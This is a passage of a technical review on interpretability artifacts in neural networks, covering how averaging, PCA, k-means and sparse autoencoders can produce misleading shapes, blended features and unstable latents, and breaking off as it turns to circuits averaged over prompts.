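Researchers have reported circles for months and days of the week in language models, and curved lines for years. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. How often two months' names appear together, adjusted for how common each name is, depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year.

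They proved that word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from such statistics, must then arrange the months in a closed loop. The two leading components are a sine and a cosine that each complete one cycle per year, with equal variance, so together they trace a circle. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so their components have steadily higher frequencies and smaller variances, as in a random walk. The predictions closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They also matched the internal representations of large language models, which the proof doesn't cover.

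The vectors resemble a random walk because of the distances between them. In the simplest version of this theory, the squared distance between the vectors for two years is proportional to 1 − exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the time between the years and σ sets how quickly the association fades. When Δ is much smaller than σ, this is close to Δ/σ, so squared distance grows in proportion to the time between the years, as it does along a random walk.

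The arch of years reflects something the model has learned, but it may show little more than that nearby years have similar vectors. The second component doesn't need a meaning of its own, such as how close a year is to the middle of the range. The circle of months also shows that December and January have similar vectors.

This complicates a rule that *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) gives for recognising phantom oscillations. Under the rule, each phantom component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. The components of the months don't fit, because they come in pairs with the same frequency. The components of the years do fit, although they come from trained models. The rule identifies smooth sequences with two ends, but it doesn't show what made them smooth.

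Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on direct associations between months. They removed every sentence containing two month names from the training text, and the circle still appeared in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the seasons and indirectly put the months in order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere that researchers had found in language models' representations of stars and other celestial objects.

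Some of these shapes are visible without averaging. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's activations form a circle for 420 prompts about days and a helix for 199 prompts about years. The steering experiments also give evidence that the model uses the weekday circle, since following the curve produced more natural outputs than cutting across it.

### A grid and a ring made by averaging

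In other cases, averaging creates much of the shape. In one experiment, researchers place 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. A language model reads a random walk of 1,400 words, in which each word is a grid neighbour of the one before, and predicts the next word. The researchers average the activations for each word over the last 200 positions and plot the 16 means along their first two principal components. The plotted means form the grid, although the model was given only the words. The original interpretation was that the model rearranges its representations into a map of the grid and uses it to predict valid steps.

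*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the plot with Llama-3.1-8B and offered a simpler explanation. Some attention heads, called previous-token heads, copy information about each word into the activation of the next one. In this task, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the grid. The mean for "apple" therefore contains "apple" plus roughly the average of its neighbours, which brings the means of adjacent words closer together.

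Arditi gave each word a random vector of 4,096 numbers, and the resulting plot had no clear shape. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each vector was enough to produce a clear grid. In the real model, individual activations formed separate clusters according to the preceding word. For instance, when "math" followed "plane", the activation tended to lie between the means for the two words. The mean for "math" combines several such clusters, one for each neighbour.

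Arditi also tested whether the model needs the grid. Induction heads, a second type of head, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what came next. Setting the outputs of the 32 strongest induction heads to zero cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads disrupted the grid and cut accuracy to about 0.30, while removing 32 other heads at random left accuracy at about 0.85. So the grid isn't sufficient for good predictions, and induction heads, a well-known copying mechanism, explain most of the performance. It remains puzzling that the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

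In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found both shapes in the means, in separate components at right angles to each other. They think local copying can't easily explain this. But principal components are always at right angles, and mixing in neighbours from both graphs might produce both shapes. Running Arditi's random vectors through the same mixture would show whether it does.

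In tests with a ring alone, the ring also became clearer on the plot as the text grew longer, but neighbouring words did not move closer together in the full space. The normalised distance between them was 0.785 for short texts and 0.828 ± 0.076 for long ones.

Their interventions provide better evidence. Adding the mean difference between grid and ring activations to a ring prompt shifted the predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors made with shuffled labels had almost no effect. The model therefore uses some information about which graph it is reading. Inserting a whole activation from a grid prompt also made the model favour grid neighbours that had never appeared next to each other in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, and the inserted activation may contain words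 that induction heads retrieved there.

Jerpelea (2026) found a similar artifact in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote ordinary-looking text, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. In a small model trained on this text, the mean activations for the eight states, one per direction, appeared in ring order on the first two principal components, which suggested that the model had learned the ring. But activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea averaged only over text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the plot.

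Jerpelea then searched the full space for the best-fitting circle in the true order, which explained 38 per cent of the variance between the eight means. The true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 ways to arrange eight states on a ring. In two control models not exposed to the ring, the true order ranked near the middle. This is good evidence that the model learned the order, but the effect is modest. Eight means vary in at most seven independent ways and a circle uses two of them, so a circle fitted to a randomly chosen order would explain two sevenths of the variance on average, or 29 per cent.

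Another check is to compare activations with behaviour. In *Context Is King* (2026), models whose activations more closely reflected a ring described in the prompt were also better at identifying neighbours on it (rank correlation 0.83). The comparison covers only eight models, and the more capable ones may simply do better on both measures.

### Turning the summary into a stand-in model

If a few principal components or cluster centres capture what matters in a set of activations, the network should still work when they replace those activations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in December 2023).

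They trained small language models on sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, as in ([]){}. The language had 20 types of bracket and allowed up to ten levels of nesting. The models had two layers, each with one attention head and activations of 32 numbers. The task was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening ones, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open.

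The first layer seems to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the correct bracket. For each token, the second layer's attention head computes two vectors, a query and a key. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of that token's key and the current token's query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It collects information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights.

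Friedman and colleagues simplified only these queries and keys, and tried two methods. In one, they applied SVD to the queries and keys together and kept the leading directions. In the other, they clustered queries and keys separately with k-means and replaced each query or key with its nearest centre. They computed the directions and centres from activations on 1,000 training sequences.

They then measured how often the original and the stand-in made the same final prediction, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights, which is zero when the weights are identical. For weights P and Q with average M, this divergence is ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

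The training set contained 200,000 sequences and each test set 20,000. A sequence's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so ([]) and {()} have the same structure.

| Test sequences | Accuracy of the original | Agreement of the simplified models |
|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training, with different bracket types | Perfect | Nearly 100% with four SVD directions |
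| New structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly lower |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Clearly lower |

On new structures the original model still worked almost perfectly, but the stand-in often gave different answers. Someone who tested only familiar structures would miss this and conclude that four of the 32 dimensions are enough. The new sequences were also longer on average, so Friedman and colleagues tested those of up to 32 tokens separately. The stand-ins made mistakes on these too, so length alone doesn't explain the gap.

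When the stand-ins made mistakes, they often picked a bracket an even number of positions from the correct one. Matching brackets are always separated by an even number of tokens, and one of the leading directions recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. The stand-ins kept the distinction between odd and even depths but lost some of the detail needed to tell one depth from another. With eight directions, the stand-in still failed at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, in some cases where the original succeeded.

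Discarding a small part of an activation can change which bracket the model predicts. Suppose the directions we keep give the correct bracket a score of 5.0 and a wrong one 5.1, while the discarded directions add 0.3 to the correct bracket's score and subtract 0.2 from the wrong one's. The correct bracket scores higher with the original activation, 5.3 to 4.9, but the wrong one scores higher with the stand-in. If scores are rarely this close on familiar sequences, the discarded directions will seem unimportant.

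The researchers also tried a simplification that doesn't depend on any sample of inputs. The second head usually gives nearly all its attention weight to one bracket, so they gave the highest-scoring token a weight of 1 and every other token 0, which they call one-hot attention. This version matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. There, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest weight but gave other tokens enough weight to make its answer wrong. A researcher using the one-hot version would therefore overestimate how well the model handles deep nesting, while one using SVD or clustering would underestimate it.

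### Which predictions suffer least

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on models with four layers and 16 attention heads, which predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on about 200,000 Java functions and simplified one head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified models matched its predictions more often for Java than for JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting. They suggest that in code written by people, other features of the context also help to predict the right bracket.

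The gap was smallest for spaces and for Java keywords such as "return", probably because nearby text contains several clues to them. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, where the model has to find one particular earlier item. Reducing a single head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, like those in the grid experiment.

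New inputs don't always cause a gap. In a task that translates phrases such as "turn thrice" into commands, the researchers tested new combinations with the verb "jump", which had appeared in training only on its own. The stand-ins matched the original model as closely as on familiar phrases. Other research had found that models that generalise well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so components and clusters found from those verbs should also work for "jump". Longer commands did produce a small gap.

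The gaps may arise because the sampled inputs lacked the features that matter in new cases, which a broader sample would fix. Or the features may have been present but too weak to affect the leading components, in which case a broader sample would help little. Refitting the components with some of the new inputs and testing on the rest would help distinguish these explanations.

A mismatch can also come from what the replacement adds. Li and Janson's work on ablation showed that inserting a mean can do damage beyond the loss of the information it replaces, and a cluster centre is also a mean. A fair test could compare the centre with a real member of the same cluster, such as its medoid.

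Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) later tested whether such summaries are stable. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, they applied clustering, dimension reduction and other methods to many public data sets, then repeated the analysis after resampling the data or adding noise. The results were often unstable, and no method was consistently the most stable across data sets. They studied tabular data, not activations. Stability is also a weaker requirement than the one Friedman and colleagues tested. Another 1,000 training sequences might give almost the same four directions, but the stand-in would still fail on new structures.

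Components and clusters are most likely to be adequate when new inputs resemble the sample and several clues support each prediction. They are riskier when the answer depends on picking out one exact item. Explained variance doesn't show which case applies, so it is safer to choose the number of components by how often the stand-in matches the original, including on unfamiliar inputs that the original handles correctly. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one head at a time, and expected that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

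## Sparse autoencoders: blended features and features far from the data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lies between k-means and principal component analysis. It rebuilds each activation from a few directions, or atoms, which it picks for that activation from a dictionary of thousands. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats all three methods as the same task, with different restrictions on the atoms and on how an activation may combine them.

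An SAE describes each activation separately, unlike a mean. But its atoms are trained to keep the average error low over a large dataset, so an atom can be a compromise between inputs and match none of them.

### Superposition

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016 (1/√4096 = 0.016).

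On this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might combine "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A later layer can read one feature by measuring the activation along that feature's direction, which gives the feature's strength plus interference from the others. If two random directions typically overlap by 0.016, then 20 other features of strength 1 typically produce interference of √20 × 0.016, or about 0.07. With 4,000 others, the interference would be about 1, as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, and SAEs rely on the same sparsity to recover the features.

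### How an SAE learns its atoms

For an activation x, an SAE calculates

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The encoder produces a, a list with one number for each latent, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's atom (a column of W_dec, usually of length 1) by the latent's number, then adds up the results and a constant vector b_dec, the decoder bias. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the average, over millions or billions of activations, of

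‖x − x̂‖² + λS(a)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. S(a) is a penalty that grows with the use of latents, and λ sets its weight. In the original version, S is the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty) and σ is a ReLU. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest values for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so k is the average number kept per activation. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets any value below it to zero. In every version, researchers have to choose L0, the average number of active latents.

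The autoencoder's loss has no term for the network's own features or for what later layers do with x. Researchers hope that the network's true features give the lowest loss, but often a different set of features gives a lower one.

### A direction that suits the average and no input

In a simple example, two features have perpendicular directions, f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when present. f1 occurs alone with probability 0.4, f2 alone with probability 0.1, both together with probability 0.2, and neither with probability 0.3.

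The simplest SAE has one latent, no biases, and a single direction l of length 1 for both encoding and decoding. Its reconstruction is (l · x) l, and its squared error is ‖x‖² − (l · x)². The best direction therefore has the largest average (l · x)². For l = (u, v), this average is

0.4u² + 0.1v² + 0.2(u + v)² = 0.6u² + 0.4uv + 0.3v²

The maximum is 0.7, at l = (0.894, 0.447), about 27 degrees from f1. Without the 0.4uv term, which comes entirely from inputs with both features, the maximum would be at f1.

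| Input | Probability | Angle from f1 | Error with l = f1 | Error with the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 alone | 0.4 | 0° | 0 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 45° | 1 | 0.2 |
| f2 alone | 0.1 | 90° | 1 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0.3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The blend has a lower average error than f1, although it does worse on the most common nonempty input. No input points in the blend's direction. If later layers also read f1 and f2 separately, the blend misdescribes how the network processes every input, so it is an aggregation artifact. Subtracting the mean first, as in PCA, would not help here, because the mean activation, (0.6, 0.3), points in the same direction as the blend.

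### What a second latent and the permitted L0 change

With two latents that can be active together, the atoms f1 and f2 reproduce every input exactly, and the average L0 is 0.4 + 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9.

If only one of the two latents can be active at a time, the correct atoms leave an error of 1 whenever both features are present, or 0.2 on average. A better pair keeps f1 and turns the other atom to (0.615, 0.788), which is 52 degrees from f1. This atom reproduces inputs with both features almost perfectly but inputs with f2 alone poorly, and the average error falls to 0.044. The limit on active latents therefore produces a blend that matches no input, even though the dictionary has room for both features.

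A third latent would remove the remaining error, even with only one latent active at a time. The atoms would be f1, f2 and (0.707, 0.707), each pointing in the direction of a real activation. But the third atom would be a single latent for a combination that the network represents as two features.

### Three documented faults

Studies since 2024 have described three ways features get mixed in SAEs. The three are easy to confuse because they can occur in the same SAE.

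| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by | The pressure to use fewer latents | Reconstruction error, with too few latents in the dictionary | Reconstruction error, with too few latents active at once |
| Relation between the features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation | Any correlation |
| Gets worse with | A wider dictionary or a lower L0 | A narrower dictionary | A lower L0 |
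| Effect on a latent | It stays off in some cases where its feature is present | It contains part of a feature that has no latent | It contains parts of features that have their own latents |

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies features that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without a feature for "starts with S". If c is the direction of the "short" feature (the child) and p is the direction of the "starts with S" feature (the parent), the activation for "short" contains p + c.

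A correct dictionary represents p + c with two latents, each with the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. An SAE can instead learn the single atom (p + c)/√2 and give it the value √2, which reconstructs the input equally well and reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for "short". Its encoder can do this by subtracting the child, since ReLU(x · (p − c)) is 1 for p and 0 for p + c. The parent's atom is still correct, but its latent no longer activates on every word that starts with S.

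The team found a clear case in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs from Google DeepMind. One latent in layer 3 was active on most tokens that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a "starts with S" direction found with a probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" part of its atom, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

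Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs tested. The measure counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and one other latent dominates, so it probably misses some. It also requires an effect on the model's answer, so it works only in about the first 17 layers of Gemma.

The atoms p and p + c both match combinations found in real activations, so absorption doesn't place atoms far from the data. Absorption does mislead anyone who treats an inactive latent as evidence that its feature is absent, which matters most if the feature is something like deception.

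Chanin and colleagues suggested several methods for learning hierarchies of features. The later Matryoshka SAE divides the dictionary into nested levels and sums a separate loss for each. The smallest level has to reconstruct activations on its own, so its general latents can't leave gaps for more specific latents to fill.

### Hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, which have a different problem because their dictionaries have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this problem in *Feature Hedging*. The single blended latent in the worked example is a case of it.

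They trained SAEs with one latent on data with two features, f1 and f2. When f2 occurred only with f1, the latent absorbed a component of f2 about a quarter as large as its component of f1. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent contained a negative component of f2. Raising the L1 penalty didn't prevent this blending in either case, but it could when the features had only a weak positive correlation.

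When the features were independent, the latent learned f1 correctly, but the decoder bias learned f2 with a strength of 0.2, the probability of f2 occurring. The SAE therefore added a fifth of f2 to every reconstruction, although f2 was always either fully present or absent.

Nobody knows the true features in language models, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging there by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents' directions had contained parts of the features that the new latents took over, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how much of the change in each old direction lay in the space spanned by the new latents' directions, and subtracted the amount expected from 64 random directions. This measure fell steeply as dictionaries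 grew from 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so changing the width can't fix both. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two faults cancel by adjusting the weight on the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE. This can work because hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. In Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores, including how well a few latents could identify a concept.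 One related score was better at higher weights, which the team could not explain. They also showed that a single weight can't always balance every group of features.

### Blending from a wrong L0

Even a dictionary with enough latents can blend features if too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this a version of hedging. They built a toy model with 50 features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 11 features were present at once. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

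At that setting, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the trained SAE. Similarly, in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, making the features more strongly correlated raised the variance that SAEs explained but slightly reduced how well their latents identified features.

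Better training wouldn't solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved, for an SAE without biases that encodes and decodes with the same directions, that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss when some inputs contain more features than the SAE is allowed to use. Turning one atom slightly towards a feature that gets left out always reduces the average error. In an experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE from the correct atoms but allowed it an L0 of only 1.8, and training moved it away from those atoms. Each affected atom gained a positive component of a feature it was correlated with, or a negative component of one it tended not to occur with. For example, a latent for French poetry might gain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

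Blending could make steering with SAE atoms unreliable. Adding a blended atom to an activation pushes the model towards several features at once, perhaps in a combination that no input produces. The negative of a feature's direction may also have no meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that blending partly explains why such steering has had disappointing results, but they did not test this.

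They suggest looking for the right L0 by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Blended atoms share components, so they should be more alike. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and latents were also best at identifying concepts around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, the curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. One value also may not suit every latent, since an L0 of 750 in Gemma seemed too high for some and too low for others. If in doubt, it is safer to start training with an L0 that is too high and then lower it, because SAEs in the toy model recovered from starting too high but not from starting too low.

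Raising L0 can also make rare latents less stable when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the rate at which rare latents stayed active from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, although reconstruction improved. Many rare latents were barely in the top k, so a small change in the activation could push them out. Adding a training objective that kept these latents ranked above their closest competitors raised the rate by about nine percentage points. Some latents may be correct to switch off, since a latent that represents a particular wording should do so when the wording changes.

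### Keeping atoms close to the data

Fel and colleagues proposed a more direct way to prevent arbitrary atoms. Their archetypal SAE requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, which for three points is the triangle they form.

Since a dataset can contain hundreds of millions of activations, k-means first reduced it to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is D = WC, where C holds the centres and each row of W holds weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version adds a small correction to each atom, giving D = WC + Λ.

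They also defined an out-of-distribution score for a dictionary of k atoms:

1 − (1/k) Σ_i max_j cos(D_i, A_j)

This compares each atom D_i with the real activation A_j whose direction is most similar. The score is 0 if every atom points in the same direction as some activation. Stability is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms from dictionaries trained with different random seeds, after matching the atoms one to one as well as possible. The table gives results for DINOv2, an image model. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its atoms from averages of data.

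| Method | Explained variance | Out-of-distribution score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.451 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.551 | 0.542 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.087 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.060 | 0.927 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE seemed to combine the accuracy of a TopK SAE with the stability of the older method. Fel and colleagues took a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the atoms recur. But the stability would also be about 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees.

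### Did the constraint make the dictionaries stable?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability came from shared starting points. At the start of training, each row of W selects a single cluster centre, so D = C. Every run used the same centres and therefore started with the same dictionary, while ordinary SAEs started from different random atoms. If two runs start with identical atoms, ending with similar ones doesn't show that the data led them to the same solution.

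Brzozowski and Chung tested this by giving archetypal SAEs random starting weights. On activations from the language model Pythia-160m, the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the atoms of two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seemed to slow convergence.

They also tested the effects of the constraint and the starting point separately on Pythia and DINOv2. The table gives the distance between matched atoms from two runs, where lower means more stable.

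| Training | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia: distance | Pythia: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal SAE without the constraint, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

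Removing the constraint made the dictionaries more stable and improved their reconstructions. The last two rows are identical because the two models are mathematically the same, so they count as one result. That result is still strong, because an ordinary SAE that started from the cluster centres was more stable than the archetypal SAE.

The reply also criticises the use of cosine similarity on uncentred activations. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but once we subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Similarly, a large mean shared by all activations makes atoms near the data look alike. The average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.298 in DINOv2 and 0.362 in Pythia, and centring reduced both to almost zero. The archetypal paper reports standardising the data, which would have prevented this. Brzozowski and Chung found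 no such step in the public notebook or code library, though its absence there doesn't establish how the published figures were calculated. If the activations were not centred, the offset could also have lowered the out-of-distribution scores.

All the figures in the last table come from centred activations, so the shared starting point is enough to explain the archetypal SAE's advantage there. However, the experiments were small, covering photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with a single choice of settings. The reply also leaves open whether the constraint has other benefits. In the original paper, archetypal atoms aligned better with the directions that image classifiers use for their classes and were better at separating objects in artificial collages. They may have aligned better partly because a class's direction often lies close to the mean activation for that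 class, which favours atoms built from averages.

### How far SAEs with different seeds agree

Many latents do not reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder direction and its atom both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 per cent of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160m and 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even when nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35 per cent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

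Latents found in only one SAE were harder to describe on average, but some had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well. The other SAE had nothing similar. Whether an SAE learns a latent that makes sense to people may therefore depend on the seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison used only atoms. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

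The unstable latents mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable latents more often represented phrases or meanings.

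An unstable atom can still lie in a part of the space that the network uses. The unstable atoms of different SAEs lay largely in the same lower-dimensional region but pointed in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 more lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe points on a plane about equally well, and each training run arrives at one of them. Something similar may happen when an SAE has to describe a curved shape, such as the circle of weekdays, with a few atoms.

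Longer training reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million, although reconstruction was already good at 5 million. They proved that the dictionaries converge with more data if, among other conditions, the loss has only one best set of features and training finds it. The features in a plane have more than one best set, so they don't meet these conditions.

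The choice of SAE also affects agreement. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 from 5 to 12 per cent, so the higher L0 that prevents blending may make a dictionary less reproducible. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost none, but they explained less of the variance.

Reproducible latents aren't necessarily correct. In the worked example, every run that finds the best single direction will learn (0.894, 0.447), because that blend gives the lowest loss whatever the seed. Absorption also lowers the loss, and Chanin and colleagues found it in SAEs with an L1 penalty, the most reproducible kind in the GPT-2 comparison. Agreement across seeds is good evidence that a latent isn't an accident of one training run, and Gerasimov and colleagues found far less agreement for a randomly initialised GPT-2. But agreement can't rule out blending or absorption, because both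 can lower the loss in every run.

### Should atoms resemble real activations?

Fel and colleagues wanted atoms near the data because a direction unrelated to real activations may not engage any mechanism in the network when researchers experiment with it. This is a sensible concern, similar to the one described earlier about hidden pathways that only artificial activations switch on. But an atom is meant to be one part of an activation, so it needn't resemble a whole activation.

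Suppose an activation is the sum of 20 equally strong features whose directions are nearly at right angles. The sum is about √20 times as long as each feature, so the correct atom for any one feature has a cosine similarity of about 1/√20, or 0.22, with the activation. If all activations were like this, a perfect dictionary would have an out-of-distribution score of about 0.78, worse than the TopK SAE's 0.551. An atom that copied an entire 20-feature activation would score 0, the best possible.

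A correct atom is close to the data only if its feature sometimes dominates an activation. If a feature has strength 5 and the 19 others in the activation have strength 1, the cosine similarity between its atom and the activation is 5/√44, or 0.75. The TopK SAE's score of 0.551 means that its atoms had an average similarity of 0.449 with their nearest activations. Correct atoms would have about the same similarity if those activations each contained five equally strong features. The dictionaries in that comparison had 2,000 atoms, about 200 of them active at a time, so the score is little reason to think that the TopK atoms were wrong. The archetypal atoms' average similarity of 0.94 might even be evidence against them, because each may contain much of what usually accompanies its feature.

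A point inside the convex hull of the data can still be an artifact, because the hull contains every average of the data. In the worked example, the inputs are the four corners of a square, and the blend (0.894, 0.447) lies inside it. The blend equals 0.447 × (1, 1) + 0.447 × (1, 0) + 0.106 × (0, 0), and these weights sum to 1. The mean (0.5, 0.5) from the first toy network, which excited a unit that no input excites, also lies in the hull of that network's activations.

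The hull can even exclude a correct atom. Let p = (1, 0) stand for "starts with S" and c = (0, 1) for "short". Because c never occurs without p, the only activations are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second coordinate never exceeds the first in their hull. No atom in the hull can point along c, so a strict archetypal SAE could not learn "short" separately from "starts with S". Centring the activations moves their mean to the origin, which puts the origin inside the hull. An atom can then point in any direction if its norm is small enough, so centring removes this restriction but also the protection against arbitrary directions.

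## Circuits averaged over many prompts

To explain how a network carries out a task, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections responsible for the task. They usually find the circuit by averaging effects over many prompts, so it may combine parts that never work together on any single prompt.

### How averaging produces a circuit

In a language model, the components are usually attention heads and MLPs. A connection runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. To test a connection, researchers run the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version that lacks the key information. They then run the original prompt again, but replace the value carried by this one connection with its value from the corrupted run. If the output changes a lot, the connection matters for that prompt.

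The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should answer "Mary". A common measure of success, L, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give the usual formula for a connection's importance, which (with the sign reversed, so that helpful connections score above zero) is

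importance of e = (1/n) Σ [L(q) − L(q with e corrupted)]

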